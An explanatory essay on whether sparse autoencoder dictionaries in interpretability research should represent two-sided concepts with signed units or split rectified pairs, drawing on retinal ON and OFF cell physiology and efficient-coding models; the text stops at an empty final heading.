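# Should interpretable dictionaries split signed directions into separate rectified units?

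## Signed directions, rectified units and sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary is a learned list of directions that researchers can combine, a few at a time, to rebuild the internal state of a neural network. The idea has long been used in signal processing and in models of the visual system. In the last few years it has become a main tool of mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out what a trained network computes by breaking its internal states into parts.

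Some directions appear to have two meaningful ends, such as "too low" and "too high". A dictionary can represent both ends with a single entry if the entry's value can be negative; otherwise, each end needs its own entry. Many sensory systems, including the retina, use separate cells for the two ends, and neuroscientists have a theory of when this is advantageous.

### Activation vectors and directions

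A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token. This list is the activation vector. It has 2,048 entries in Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, the two small open models on which Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, ran their experiments. A single entry usually means little to a human reader. Concepts seem to correspond to directions through the whole space of vectors, and Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, write this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as a sum:

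x = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + residual

Here x is the activation vector, each h is the direction of one concept, and each α is the amount of that concept present. Most of the α's are zero on any token, because a token carries only a few concepts. There also seem to be more concepts than x has entries, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Researchers call this superposition.

Wieciech and colleagues mention an axis from "pressure too low" to "pressure too high", and it will serve as the running example. Let d be a vector of length one that points towards the "too high" pole, and let b be a fixed reference vector. The coordinate of an activation along the axis is

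a = d · (x − b),

which means: subtract b from x, multiply the result by d entry by entry, and add up the products. Three short inputs, with invented numbers, cover the cases that matter:

- "The gauge is far past the red line" has coordinate +2.
- "The invoice came on Tuesday" has coordinate 0.
- "The tyre has gone soft" has coordinate −1.5.

In a toy network with three entries per vector, d might be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b might be (1, 1, 1). If the gauge sentence produces x = (2.2, 2.6, 1), then x − b = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and the coordinate is 0.72 + 1.28 = 2. The tyre sentence might produce (0.1, −0.2, 1), which gives −0.54 − 0.96 = −1.5. The invoice sentence might produce (1, 1, 4). That vector is far from b, so it carries plenty of information, but its difference from b, (0, 0, 3), is at right angles to the pressure axis, so the coordinate is 0.

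Most text has nothing to do with pressure, so the coordinate is usually at or near 0. This is its resting value, meaning the value from which a variable departs in one or both directions.

### Rebuilding a vector from a few units

A dictionary approximates each activation vector as

x ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … ,

where every term belongs to one unit. The number z is the unit's activation on this input, and the vector w is its decoder direction, which is the same for all inputs. Training has to find both. In the version that Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. Every w must have length one, since otherwise the optimiser could shrink the penalty for free by making the activations small and the directions long.

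Finding the best activations for a new input is an optimisation problem, which is slow to solve for millions of tokens. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the optimisation with one pass through a small network. An encoder computes the activations by multiplying x by a matrix, adding a bias and applying a simple nonlinear function. A decoder then forms the weighted sum above. The dictionary usually has many more units than the vector has entries. Wieciech and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 units on 2,048-entry vectors, and made their main comparison with about 64 units active per token.

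That figure of 64 is the L0, which *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines as the number of non-zero activations on an input, typically averaged over a batch. The choice of L0 affects the units as well as the reconstruction. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE with too low an L0 blends correlated concepts into the same units, whether the correlation is positive or negative. The two poles of an axis are negatively correlated by construction, so the choice of L0 is directly relevant to them.

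A dead unit is one that never, or almost never, becomes active. It takes up an entry in the dictionary and contributes nothing.

The similar term "dead zone" instead refers to the range of inputs around rest for which a unit outputs exactly zero. Units need a dead zone because coordinates in a real network are seldom exactly zero. Directions overlap, so the invoice sentence would more likely land at 0.1 or −0.2 on the pressure axis than at 0. A unit that passed such values on would be active on nearly every token. With a dead zone from −0.5 to 0.5, a signed unit outputs zero for the invoice and still responds to the gauge and the tyre.

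### One signed unit or a split pair

Most SAEs in current use have rectified units, meaning the encoder replaces any negative value with zero. A dictionary doesn't need this restriction. Classical sparse coding uses signed activations, and Dorrell calls the restriction "a common but non-essential choice", one that reflects the idea that a component should contribute in one direction only.

The restriction changes what a given set of decoder directions can reconstruct. A signed unit can reach any point on the line through b along d, but a single rectified unit can reach only the half on the "too high" side. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) states the general result that the reconstructions of a rectified SAE lie in a cone. On the three pressure inputs, the single rectified unit outputs 2, 0 and 0, so its output is the same for the soft tyre and the invoice.

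A further unit with decoder direction −d repairs the loss, because of an identity that holds for any number a:

a = max(a, 0) − max(−a, 0)

The term max(a, 0) is the positive part of a, and max(−a, 0) is the size of its negative part. At least one of them is always zero. If a unit pointing along d carries the positive part and a unit pointing along −d carries the negative part, together they contribute max(a, 0)·d + max(−a, 0)·(−d), which equals a·d, the same vector the signed unit adds.

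| Input | Signed unit, a | "Too high" unit, max(a, 0) | "Too low" unit, max(−a, 0) | Difference of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge is far past the red line | +2 | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0 = +2 |
| The invoice came on Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| The tyre has gone soft | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 |

Two rectified units that represent the two poles of one direction form a split pair. Their decoder directions are antipodal, so their cosine similarity is −1, on a scale where vectors pointing the same way score 1 and vectors at right angles score 0.

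Splitting the signed unit into two rectified units doesn't change the usual measures of sparsity. The signed unit is active on two of the three inputs, and exactly one of the pair is active on those same inputs, so either design adds two thirds to the average L0 of this tiny dataset. A penalty on the size of activations is also the same, because the positive and negative parts add up to the absolute value of a. However, the split increases the number of dictionary entries from one to two. If the training text never mentioned low pressure, the "too low" unit would be dead and its entry wasted, whereas a signed unit would never go negative.

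Under the identity, every signed value corresponds to a pair of rectified values, but a pair can also take on states that no signed unit has. For example, both members could be active at once, at 3 and 1, and together still add 2·d. Training discourages this because the pair then incurs a penalty of 4 for a contribution it could make with a penalty of 2. Nothing keeps the members' decoder directions exactly opposite or their thresholds equal either, and if these drift, the pair is no longer equivalent to one signed unit.

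Nearly antipodal pairs of units occur in trained SAEs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined units that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, mostly in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. They compared each unit with every other, multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions, and kept the highest product. An exactly antipodal partner gives (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most of these frequently active units scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. Two identical units would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues looked for duplicates and found none.

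### ON and OFF cells

The biological counterpart of a split pair is an ON cell, which fires when a stimulus such as light intensity increases, and an OFF cell, which fires when it decreases. This division is widespread. *Functional diversity among sensory neurons from efficient coding principles* (Gjorgjieva, Meister and Sompolinsky, 2019) lists examples from vertebrate and invertebrate vision, temperature sensing and chemical sensing.

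A neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes per second, so a lone ON cell could signal both increases and decreases only if it kept firing at rest, leaving room for its rate to fall. In the tyre-pressure example, at one spike per second per unit of coordinate, it would need a resting rate of at least 1.5 spikes per second to represent the soft tyre. If an ON cell signals increases and an OFF cell signals decreases, both can stay silent at rest.

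Arguments of this kind belong to efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory neurons carry as much information as they can within limits on energy, firing rate and noise. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, divide any such theory into four parts: a quantity to maximise, often the information that responses carry about the stimulus; a penalty or constraint, such as one on the energy each spike uses; a statistical description of natural inputs; and an assumed form for how neurons turn inputs into responses. The best code may change if any of these parts changes. For example, Gjorgjieva, Sompolinsky and Meister (2014), in *Benefits of pathway splitting in sensory coding*, found that when each neuron's maximal firing rate is capped, an ON–OFF pair transmits no more information than two ON cells but uses fewer spikes.

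The analogy with SAEs is weak here. A neuron's firing rate cannot go below zero, so a nervous system can represent a signed quantity only with a raised baseline or a second cell. The designer of an SAE can avoid both by allowing negative activations. Any argument for splitting that depends on the drawbacks of a raised baseline therefore needs further justification before it applies to a dictionary.

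### Three questions about one axis

Much of the disagreement over signed units comes from treating separate questions about the data, the network and the dictionary as one.

**Can the variable move in both directions from its resting value?** Pressure can, but Hebrew script, which Zhu and colleagues list among known SAE units, cannot. A token may be in Hebrew or not, but Hebrew has no opposite. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats sentiment and political leaning as inherently two-sided.

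The sign of a coordinate is a poor guide to whether a concept has two poles, because it depends on where the reference vector b lies. Suppose a concept is present at strength 2 on half of all tokens and absent on the rest. If b sits at the average, the coordinate is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, so presence and absence look like two poles. The distinction between one pole and two also matters in the theory of neurons. The 2014 work on pathway splitting found that an ON–OFF pair gives the largest savings for rare, large events of either polarity. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) showed that a single channel is better for a variable that is never negative and often exactly zero. Both variables are sparse, but they differ in whether they depart from their resting value in both directions or only one.

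Whether the network treats the two poles as opposites depends on what later layers do with the coordinate. For example, high and low pressure could both raise the probability of the word "warning". Pressure would still be a two-sided variable, but both poles would affect that output in the same way.

The natural test is to push an activation towards one pole, then towards the other, and compare the effects. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) reports a version of this test on individual neurons of a protein model, labelled as standing for high or low values of a property. Reversing the sign completely inverted the effect on the GRAVY score, a measure of how strongly a protein repels water. The results for an instability index had no clear direction. Reversing the "low" neurons for molecular weight produced heavier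 proteins, and so did reversing the "high" neurons. We would not expect this if the two labels marked opposite ends of a single axis.

The evidence from SAE units is similarly mixed. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) turns decoder directions into short verbal descriptions. Reversing a direction changed "lessons learned" to "lesson plan" in one case and "recent events and time" to "dates and years" in another, both neighbouring topics. These are a few selected cases from units that training never allowed to go negative, so they are weak evidence about axes with two poles. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) sorts units by the shape of their effects on the model's output, with one class for rays, which run one way, and another for axes or antipodal structure. Many units fit neither class, and some spread their effects over several dimensions.

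Zhu and colleagues argue for signed units because many semantic axes have two sides, and a rectified SAE either splits such a concept into two fragments or loses one side. Their example is a signed unit that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Wieciech and colleagues add that a second entry for the opposite direction takes up space in the dictionary without extending what it can represent.

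Both points hold where the pair is an exact rewriting of one signed value, as the identity above shows. For the same reason, reconstruction alone gives no basis for choosing between the designs once the rectified dictionary has room for both members. The choice then depends on how many entries the dictionary can have, whether training finds the pair, whether a signed unit ends up with two unrelated concepts at its ends, and what someone reading the activations needs to know. Inspecting a trained SAE does not settle the choice either. Dorrell explains antipodal pairs of frequently active units with a toy model whose data vary along a single line. That model has no later layers, and the pairs follow from the training objective and the distribution of the data. Finding such a pair in a real SAE is therefore little evidence that the network itself keeps the two poles apart.

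## What recordings show about ON and OFF cells

It is hard to say why an SAE has antipodal pairs, because they form during training along with everything else. The retina's split is easier to study because physiologists can trace it to one synapse, block one half with a drug, and record what changes further along. Their recordings confirm that increases and decreases have separate pathways. However, the pathways differ in threshold, strength and resting activity, so an ON cell and an OFF cell are much less closely matched than the two rectified units in the pressure example.

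### One transmitter and two receptors

In the retina, photoreceptors absorb light and pass a signal to bipolar cells, which relay it to ganglion cells, which send spikes along the optic nerve to the brain. All photoreceptors respond to light with the same sign. In the dark, their membrane voltage is relatively high and they release the transmitter glutamate continuously. Light lowers the voltage and reduces the release.

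*On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system* (2022) describes how the pathways divide at the bipolar cells. An OFF bipolar cell has ionotropic glutamate receptors, which are ion channels that glutamate opens. Glutamate therefore raises the cell's voltage, so the voltage follows the photoreceptor's and is high in the dark and low in the light. An ON bipolar cell has a different receptor, mGluR6, which is not itself a channel. When glutamate binds to mGluR6, it starts a chemical cascade that closes a separate channel, TRPM1, and the cell's voltage falls. In the light there is less glutamate, so TRPM1 opens and the voltage rises.

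In the MIT lecture *Lec 4*, the physiologist Peter Schiller describes the result as a double-ended system created from a single-ended one. Neither end is rectified yet, since each bipolar cell's voltage can rise above or fall below rest. In the notation of the pressure example, the synapse produces a and −a. The cut at zero that would turn these into max(a, 0) and max(−a, 0) comes later and is much sharper in OFF cells than in ON cells.

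The mGluR6 cascade is common to vertebrates, according to *Glutamate transporters are involved in direct inhibitory synaptic transmission* (2024), although ON bipolar cells also have an alternative glutamate input. In mammals, only the bipolar cells that serve cones, the photoreceptors for daylight, are divided into ON and OFF types. Those that serve rods, the photoreceptors for dim light, are all ON cells, as *Different Activity Patterns in Retinal Ganglion Cells* notes.

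### Blocking the ON pathway

The drug APB, a synthetic relative of glutamate, can selectively silence ON bipolar cells because only they rely on the receptor mGluR6. APB binds to mGluR6 as glutamate would, so the ON bipolar cell stays in its dark state regardless of the light level. Later papers mostly use the L form of APB, L-AP-4.

Other researchers had already tried APB on isolated eyes of the mudpuppy and the rabbit. In *Central connections of the retinal ON and OFF pathways*, Schiller (1982) infused it into the eyes of rhesus monkeys while recording from the lateral geniculate nucleus (the part of the thalamus that relays visual signals) and the visual cortex. One tube carried fluid into the eye and another let it out, so the pressure did not build up and kill the cells. The experimenter could add APB to the fluid and later wash it out.

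Under the drug APB, ON-centre cells in the thalamus stopped responding. Light excites these cells when it falls in the middle of their receptive field (the patch of the visual scene to which a cell responds) and inhibits them when it falls on the surrounding ring. OFF-centre cells, which have the opposite arrangement, responded almost as before. The ON cells recovered after the drug was washed out, so it had not killed them. In the cortex, responses to light edges disappeared, but cells kept their preferences for particular orientations and directions of motion.

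OFF-centre cells kept the antagonism between their centre and surround when the ON pathway was silent, so the antagonism must come from something other than interaction between ON and OFF cells. This result also counted against some researchers' proposal that the retina has both types of cell in order to produce that antagonism.

Dolan and Schiller (1994), in *Effects of ON channel blockade with 2-amino-4-phosphonobutyrate (APB)*, ran four experiments on how monkeys perceive brightness and contrast while APB blocked the ON channel. Zaghloul, Boahen and Demb (2003), in *Different Circuits for ON and OFF Retinal Ganglion Cells*, summarise these and earlier experiments as showing that the block reduced sensitivity to contrast, especially for stimuli brighter than the background.

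Researchers can also leave a population out of the analysis instead of silencing it in the eye. *Reconstruction of natural images from responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* describes linear reconstructions of 2,250 images from the spikes of parasol cells, one class of ganglion cell. The correlation between reconstruction and image was 0.76 with both types, 0.64 with ON cells alone and 0.67 with OFF cells alone. The two types differed more when bright and dark pixels were scored separately: for pixels brighter than the mean, the correlation was 0.57 with ON cells alone and 0.26 with OFF cells alone, and for darker pixels it was 0.31 and 0.68. A lone rectified unit fails in the same way when it gives the soft tyre and the invoice the same output. The retinal failure is less severe, partly because both types encode a narrow range of middle intensities.

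### How the two pathways differ

If ON and OFF cells were an exact split pair, reversing the sign of the stimulus would turn one cell's response into the other's. Zaghloul and colleagues tested this on 17 ON and 30 OFF ganglion cells of a single class in the guinea pig retina. The responses were close to mirror images in timing but not in strength.

The table gives firing rates in spikes per second. Contrast here is the flash's intensity minus the background's, divided by the background's, so a contrast of −0.2 means the flash is 20% darker than the background.

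| Measurement | ON cells | OFF cells |
|---|---|---|
| Firing at rest | 18.4 | 6.6 |
| Peak firing | 71 | 120 |
| Change at contrast +0.2 | +27 | 0 |
| Change at contrast −0.2 | −3 | +5, not reliably different from zero |

At a contrast of −0.4, the OFF cells increased their firing by 44 spikes per second. An OFF cell therefore behaves much like a rectified unit with a dead zone, responding strongly to large decrements and hardly at all to small changes. An ON cell is closer to a signed unit with a raised baseline, because it fires at rest, speeds up for a small increment and slows down slightly for a small decrement. The textbook picture in which both cells stay silent at rest fits the OFF cells better than the ON cells.

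Similar differences appear in other mammals. *Luminance Contrast Shifts Dominance Balance between ON and OFF Pathways* (2023) describes a general pattern in which ON pathways are more sensitive to low contrast and OFF pathways have the larger maximum response. It models both with the same curve:

R = Rmax · Cⁿ / (C50ⁿ + Cⁿ)

R is the response to contrast C, Rmax is the largest possible response, C50 is the contrast that gives half of Rmax, and n sets the steepness. As an illustration, let n be 2 for both cells, with an Rmax of 70 and a C50 of 0.3 for the ON cell, and an Rmax of 120 and a C50 of 0.6 for the OFF cell. At a contrast of 0.2, the ON cell's response is about 22 and the OFF cell's is 12. At full contrast, the OFF cell responds more strongly, at about 88 compared with 64 for the ON cell. These numbers are illustrative, but curves of this shape reproduced measurements in human observers.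 Light stimuli should be easier to see at low contrast and dark stimuli at high contrast.

Some of the asymmetries are modest, and not all of them appear in every recording. In the mouse thalamus, *Visual Receptive Field Properties of Neurons in the Mouse Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* reports a C50 of 0.47 for ON-centre cells and 0.56 for OFF-centre cells, and a contrast gain (how steeply the response grows with contrast) of 1.10 for ON and 0.87 for OFF. But the two types were about equally common, with 90 ON cells and 95 OFF cells, and their receptive-field sizes and resting activity overlapped considerably.

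In the guinea pig, the ON pathway also inhibits OFF cells, but Zaghloul and colleagues found no matching inhibition of ON cells by the OFF pathway. An ON cell's voltage falls in response to darkness because its excitatory input weakens. An OFF cell's voltage falls in response to light mainly because the ON pathway inhibits it through amacrine cells, which are interneurons within the retina. This inhibition is also present at rest. When Zaghloul and colleagues blocked the ON pathway with L-AP-4, the average resting rate of three OFF cells rose from 5.5 to 19.5 spikes per second, and the cells began to respond to low contrasts.

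This complicates the blockade experiments. An OFF cell with a raised resting rate can signal brightening by firing more slowly, as a signed unit would. If the monkey's OFF cells change in the same way, the altered OFF pathway may account for some of its remaining sensitivity to light stimuli, and the experiments would then underestimate the ON pathway's normal contribution. Schiller's recordings are somewhat reassuring because APB had little effect on OFF-centre responses in the monkey thalamus. In rats, though, *Effects of the Concomitant Activation of ON and OFF Retinal Ganglion Cells* describes strong responses to light after L-AP-4 and interprets them as support for this resting inhibition.

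### Dark contrasts in natural scenes

OFF ganglion cells are more numerous than ON cells and have smaller dendritic fields, the areas over which they collect input. Their dendrites also branch more densely, so they collect more synapses for each degree of the visual scene. In *Retina is structured to process an excess of darkness in natural scenes* (2010), Ratliff, Borghuis and colleagues reasoned that if the retina devotes more resources to darkness, natural images should contain more dark information than bright. They found that this was true over a range of spatial scales. They then computed which arrangements of cells would encode such images best, and these also had smaller and more numerous OFF elements.

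Vijay Balasubramanian, one of the researchers, put the imbalance at "about twice as much brain activity responding to darker spots" in Medical Xpress' *The world is full of darkness* (2010). This figure, from a press release, describes neural activity and does not imply that there are twice as many dark pixels as bright ones.

Cooper and Norcia (2015), in *Predicting Cortical Dark/Bright Asymmetries from Natural Image Statistics and Early Visual Transforms*, passed 200 calibrated photographs through a filter that subtracts the average brightness of a larger surrounding region from that of a small central one, then divides by the local brightness. They put positive results into a "bright" image and negative results into a "dark" one, which is the same operation as splitting a signed coordinate into two rectified ones. They found an excess of dark contrasts, which was greater at high contrast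 and in large-scale patterns. The greater excess at high contrast fits the physiology well, because OFF cells respond most strongly there.

A skewed distribution of brightness is enough to produce an excess of dark patches. If five patches have intensities 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, their mean is 2, so four patches are darker than the mean and one is brighter. Relative to the median, which is 1, one patch is bright and none are dark. The excess of darkness therefore depends partly on the reference point, just as the sign of an activation's coordinate depends on the reference vector b.

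The definition of contrast also matters. For a spot of intensity s on a background of intensity b, Weber contrast is (s − b)/b and Michelson contrast is (s − b)/(s + b). A spot with twice the background intensity has a Weber contrast of +1, and a spot with half the background intensity has a Weber contrast of −0.5. Their Michelson contrasts are +0.33 and −0.33. Cooper and Norcia used both definitions, and also tried a simpler filter, to check that their results did not depend on one formula.

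The match between scenes and cells suggests that splitting has an advantage that the identity for split pairs does not capture. When each pole has its own cells, evolution can adjust their number, size and threshold to how often that pole occurs and how strongly. The two members of a split pair in a dictionary can similarly be adjusted separately.

### Combined cells and one-sided behaviours

Most of this evidence comes from mammals, and bird retinas look quite different. Seifert, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Birds multiplex spectral and temporal visual information via retinal On- and Off-channels*, recorded 3,987 cells from the retinas of 14 chicks while flashing white and coloured lights. About 67% of the cells belonged to groups that responded both when the light came on and when it went off, about 26% to groups dominated by ON responses, and only 4.5% to the group dominated by OFF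 responses. Cells that respond to both changes are also dominant in salamanders and turtles, and made up roughly a third of cells in larval zebrafish. The proportions for chicks are uncertain because the recordings captured only about 1% of the ganglion cells above the electrodes, and that sample may not be representative.

A combined cell fires more for both kinds of change, so it is not the biological equivalent of a signed unit. On the pressure inputs it would output something like 2, 0 and 1.5, the absolute value of a. Such a code would lose the sign if it carried only the number of spikes. In the chick, however, the ON and OFF halves of the response differ in other ways. OFF circuits carry fast information about brightness, while ON circuits are slower and carry most of the information about colour. Seifert and colleagues conclude that most of the chick's output cells send both kinds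 of information at once. In principle, a later stage could use the timing to tell which half of the response it was receiving.

Other exceptions concern how the brain uses the signals. Researchers used genetically modified mice to find out which behaviours each retinal pathway supports. They tested whether a mouse saw a flash of light, whether its pupils constricted, and whether its daily rhythm followed the light cycle, as one of them told Boye for an article in *The Ophthalmologist*. The OFF pathway could support seeing but could not set the daily rhythm, and cone responses did not drive the pupil. ON pathways fed by rods could drive both the rhythm and the pupil over a wide range of light levels. The OFF pathway may therefore serve only image-forming vision. ON cells fire at rest, so their rate can fall as well as rise. That may be enough for a response that follows the overall light level,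 but the experiments did not test this explanation.

Near the limit of sensitivity, human vision also depends on ON cells and not OFF cells. *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* (Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues, 2024) showed this by comparing people's perception with the spikes of primate ganglion cells under closely matched conditions. Nonlinear processing in the ON pathway also prevented people from perceiving single photons, so even the more sensitive pathway discards some very small signals.

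### Why the split evolved

Flies have a similar division, although their eyes are built very differently from ours. In the fruit fly, T4 cells respond to moving edges that brighten the scene, and T5 cells respond to moving edges that darken it. Blocking either type impairs the responses of later neurons to the corresponding edges, and blocking both eliminates those neurons' responses to motion.

An arrangement shared by flies, vertebrates and senses other than vision is not necessarily efficient. In *A common evolutionary origin for the ON- and OFF-edge motion detection pathways*, Shinomiya, Takemura and colleagues (2015) propose that T4 and T5 descend from one ancestral cell type that duplicated. The two types have similar shapes, use the same transmitter, and switch on the same gene early in development. Shinomiya and colleagues suggest that common descent explains the cells' deeper similarities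 better than the demands of detecting opposite edges do. Duplication would explain where the second cell type came from, but not why natural selection kept it.

Recordings alone cannot answer that second question, because they come only from the retinas that evolved. To show that splitting is beneficial, researchers have to compare those retinas with alternatives that may never have existed, such as a retina with only ON cells and a higher resting rate. Theorists make this comparison with models of energy use and noise, and physiologists can test those models' assumptions and predictions.

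So far, recordings only partly support the predictions of efficient coding. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (2026) reports that the receptive fields of four types of primate ganglion cell changed under natural stimulation roughly as the theory predicts. In three of the four types, though, the changes did not remove much of the redundancy in responses to natural films, which the theory says is their purpose. In *Information processing in the LGN*, Pregowska, Casti and colleagues (2019) compared spikes and information in 11 cells from the cat thalamus. The firing rate and the estimated information rate rose and fell together in the five OFF cells, but often did not in the six ON cells. Eleven cells are too few to establish a general rule, but the difference is a reason for caution about any model that assumes a spike carries the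 same amount of information in both pathways.

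## The energy case for splitting

The simplest alternative to an ON–OFF pair is a pair of ON cells. In 2014, Gjorgjieva and colleagues calculated how well each pair could encode a single number, such as the brightness of one spot, after optimizing both for the task. The ON–OFF pair usually needed fewer spikes. The reduction ranges from almost nothing to an arbitrarily large factor, depending on what limits the cells' firing, how the brain decodes their output, and how rarely the number moves far from its resting value.

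### The two-neuron model

Both neurons respond to the same number, s. An ON cell fires at a fixed maximal rate whenever s is above its threshold and is silent otherwise. An OFF cell fires at the same rate whenever s is below its threshold. Leaving out intermediate rates is a simplification, but it is partly justified because earlier theorists had proved that an all-or-nothing response is the best one under certain constraints. Gjorgjieva and colleagues also later substituted smooth response curves from real cells.

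A downstream reader counts spikes over only a short window, typically 10 to 50 milliseconds for the retina, and the count varies at random. Let R be the expected number of spikes per window when s is on the firing side of a cell's threshold. Under Poisson statistics, the standard model for independent random events, the probability of exactly k spikes is Rᵏe⁻ᴿ/k!, so the probability of no spikes is q = e⁻ᴿ. A cell that should be firing therefore produces no spikes in 37% of windows if R is 1, and in fewer than one in 20,000 if R is 10.

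This noise can hide a signal but cannot create a false one, because a cell never fires when s is on the silent side of its threshold. A single spike therefore shows which side of the threshold s is on. Further spikes in the same window add no information, so the reader only has to detect whether each cell fired.

### Three regions and log₂(3) bits

Mutual information measures how much, on average, the spikes reduce uncertainty about s. The unit is the bit: a response that narrows eight equally likely possibilities to four carries one bit. It is the difference between two entropies,

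I = H(response) − H(response given s), where H = −Σ p log₂ p.

The first term measures how varied the responses are, and the second measures how much of that variety is noise.

When R is very large, cells almost never miss, so the second term approaches zero. An ON–OFF pair whose OFF threshold lies below its ON threshold has three possible responses: only the OFF cell fires, neither fires, or only the ON cell fires. The entropy of three outcomes is greatest when they are equally likely, so the best thresholds divide the stimulus distribution into three regions of equal probability. The information is then −3 × (1/3) × log₂(1/3) = log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits.

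Two ON cells with different thresholds also have three responses: neither fires, only the cell with the lower threshold fires, or both fire. They reach the same 1.58 bits with the same two cuts but use more spikes. In the ON–OFF pair, each cell fires for a third of stimuli, so the average total is 2R/3 spikes per window. In the ON–ON pair, the high-threshold cell fires for a third of stimuli and the low-threshold cell for two thirds, so the average total is R, or 50% more.

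Two ON cells with the same threshold can distinguish only two regions, so they can encode only one bit. The cells of the ON–ON pair in this comparison are therefore already specialised, by threshold instead of polarity.

### A limit on the peak rate

A neuron needs a brief recovery period after each spike, which limits its maximal rate and hence R. Gjorgjieva and colleagues found that when this is the only limit, the two systems carry exactly the same information at every value of R, including low values where cells often miss the stimulus. In 2014, they had no intuitive explanation for this result.

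The argument in their 2019 paper starts with the high-threshold ON cell that both systems contain. If that cell has fired, s is above its threshold, and the other cell adds no information, because a second ON cell is always on its firing side there and an OFF cell is always on its silent side. If the first cell has not fired, the second must divide the remaining possibilities as informatively as it can. How informative the split is depends only on the share of those possibilities for which the second cell fires, and either type of cell can reach the best share with a suitable threshold.

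The same argument explains the extra spikes. When the first cell is silent, a second ON cell fires as often as an OFF cell would. But it also fires in windows where the first cell has fired, and those spikes add no information. The ON-ON system therefore uses 1 + (1 − q)/2 times as many spikes as the ON-OFF system.

The table gives three cases. The information values come from Gjorgjieva and colleagues in 2019, and the spike counts follow from their formulas.

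| R | Information in either pair (bits) | Mean spikes per window, ON–OFF | Mean spikes per window, ON–ON | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.075 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.771 | 0.655 | 0.862 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 6.67 | 10.0 | 1.50 |

The saving is small when R is low because the first cell seldom transmits its signal successfully, so a second ON cell's spikes are usually useful as a backup.

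### A limit on the average rate

An energy budget limits the average firing rate over all stimuli, but not the peak rate. A cell can fire fast for a few stimuli or slowly for many, and the two cells can divide the budget unequally. In the best ON–ON pair, the low-threshold cell fires about two thirds of the spikes.

With this limit, the ON–OFF pair carries up to about 15% more information than the ON–ON pair. The advantage peaks when the two cells together are allowed 0.4 spikes per window. It disappears with very few spikes, when either pair can signal only a tiny range of stimuli, and with very many, when both reach the ceiling of log₂(3) bits. To match the ON–OFF pair's information, the ON–ON pair needs up to 50% more spikes.

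For comparison, Gjorgjieva and colleagues calculated the benefit of decorrelation, in which neighbouring cells inhibit one another to reduce redundancy in their signals. Many researchers consider the explanation of decorrelation a major success of efficient coding. For two cells with nearly identical inputs and no noise, decorrelation raises the information from log₂(3) to 2 bits, a gain of 26%. A gain of 15% is smaller but in the same range.

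Whether a limit on average firing rate is realistic depends on how much energy spikes use. Balasubramanian and Berry (2001), in *Metabolically Efficient Codes in The Retina*, simulated the electric currents in a salamander ganglion cell as it fired bursts of different lengths. The cell uses energy to pump back the ions that flow during a spike, so total charge is a measure of energy use. The charge increased linearly with the number of spikes and was far greater than the leakage at rest.

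Real firing rates also suggest an energy limit. Balasubramanian and Berry estimated that a typical neuron would transmit the most information at about 100 spikes per second, yet salamander ganglion cells fire only 1 to 5 times per second. In 12 recorded cells, the mix of short and long bursts closely matched the mix that maximises information per unit of energy. This match is somewhat weaker evidence because they adjusted the relative energy use of a spike separately for each cell. Still, the model could not explain why long bursts were so rare if it assumed that all bursts used the same amount of energy.

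*Metabolically Efficient Information Processing*, by Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry, distinguishes two kinds of efficiency. An animal in a hurry, such as a cheetah chasing a gazelle, needs the most information per second that its energy supply allows, while one exploring at leisure should maximise information per unit of energy. The ON–OFF pair has an advantage under both standards.

### Response curves from real cells

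Gjorgjieva and colleagues then replaced the all-or-nothing responses with S-shaped curves fitted to salamander and macaque ganglion cells. They also replaced Poisson noise with the more regular spike counts measured in salamanders. They drew stimuli from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, roughly like the signals that reach ganglion cells from natural scenes.

Gjorgjieva and colleagues first fixed the peak firing rate at its recorded value. The ON–ON and ON–OFF pairs again carried almost the same information, but the ON–ON pair needed 1.73 times as many spikes as the ON–OFF pair with salamander curves and 1.50 times as many with macaque curves. However, the model cells fired much more often than real ones. When the researchers instead fixed the average rate at its recorded value, the ON–OFF pair carried 1.3 times as much information as the ON–ON pair for the salamander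 and 1.4 times as much for the macaque.

| | Salamander | Macaque |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded average rate (spikes per second) | 1.1 | 30 |
| Average rate in the model with a peak limit | 12–32 | 65–132 |
| Recorded threshold (standard deviations from the median) | 2 | 1.3 |
| Threshold in the model with a peak limit | 0.3–0.5 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Threshold in the model with an average limit | 2.0 | 1.1–1.9 |

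The thresholds are the best evidence in the paper that energy matters to the retina. The optimisation produced them, and they agree with the recordings only when the model limits average firing. This version of the model also optimised the peak rates, which came out near the recorded ones, at 12 to 38 spikes per second for the salamander (48 in recordings) and 200 to 580 for the macaque (220 in recordings).

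### A cell that fires at both extremes

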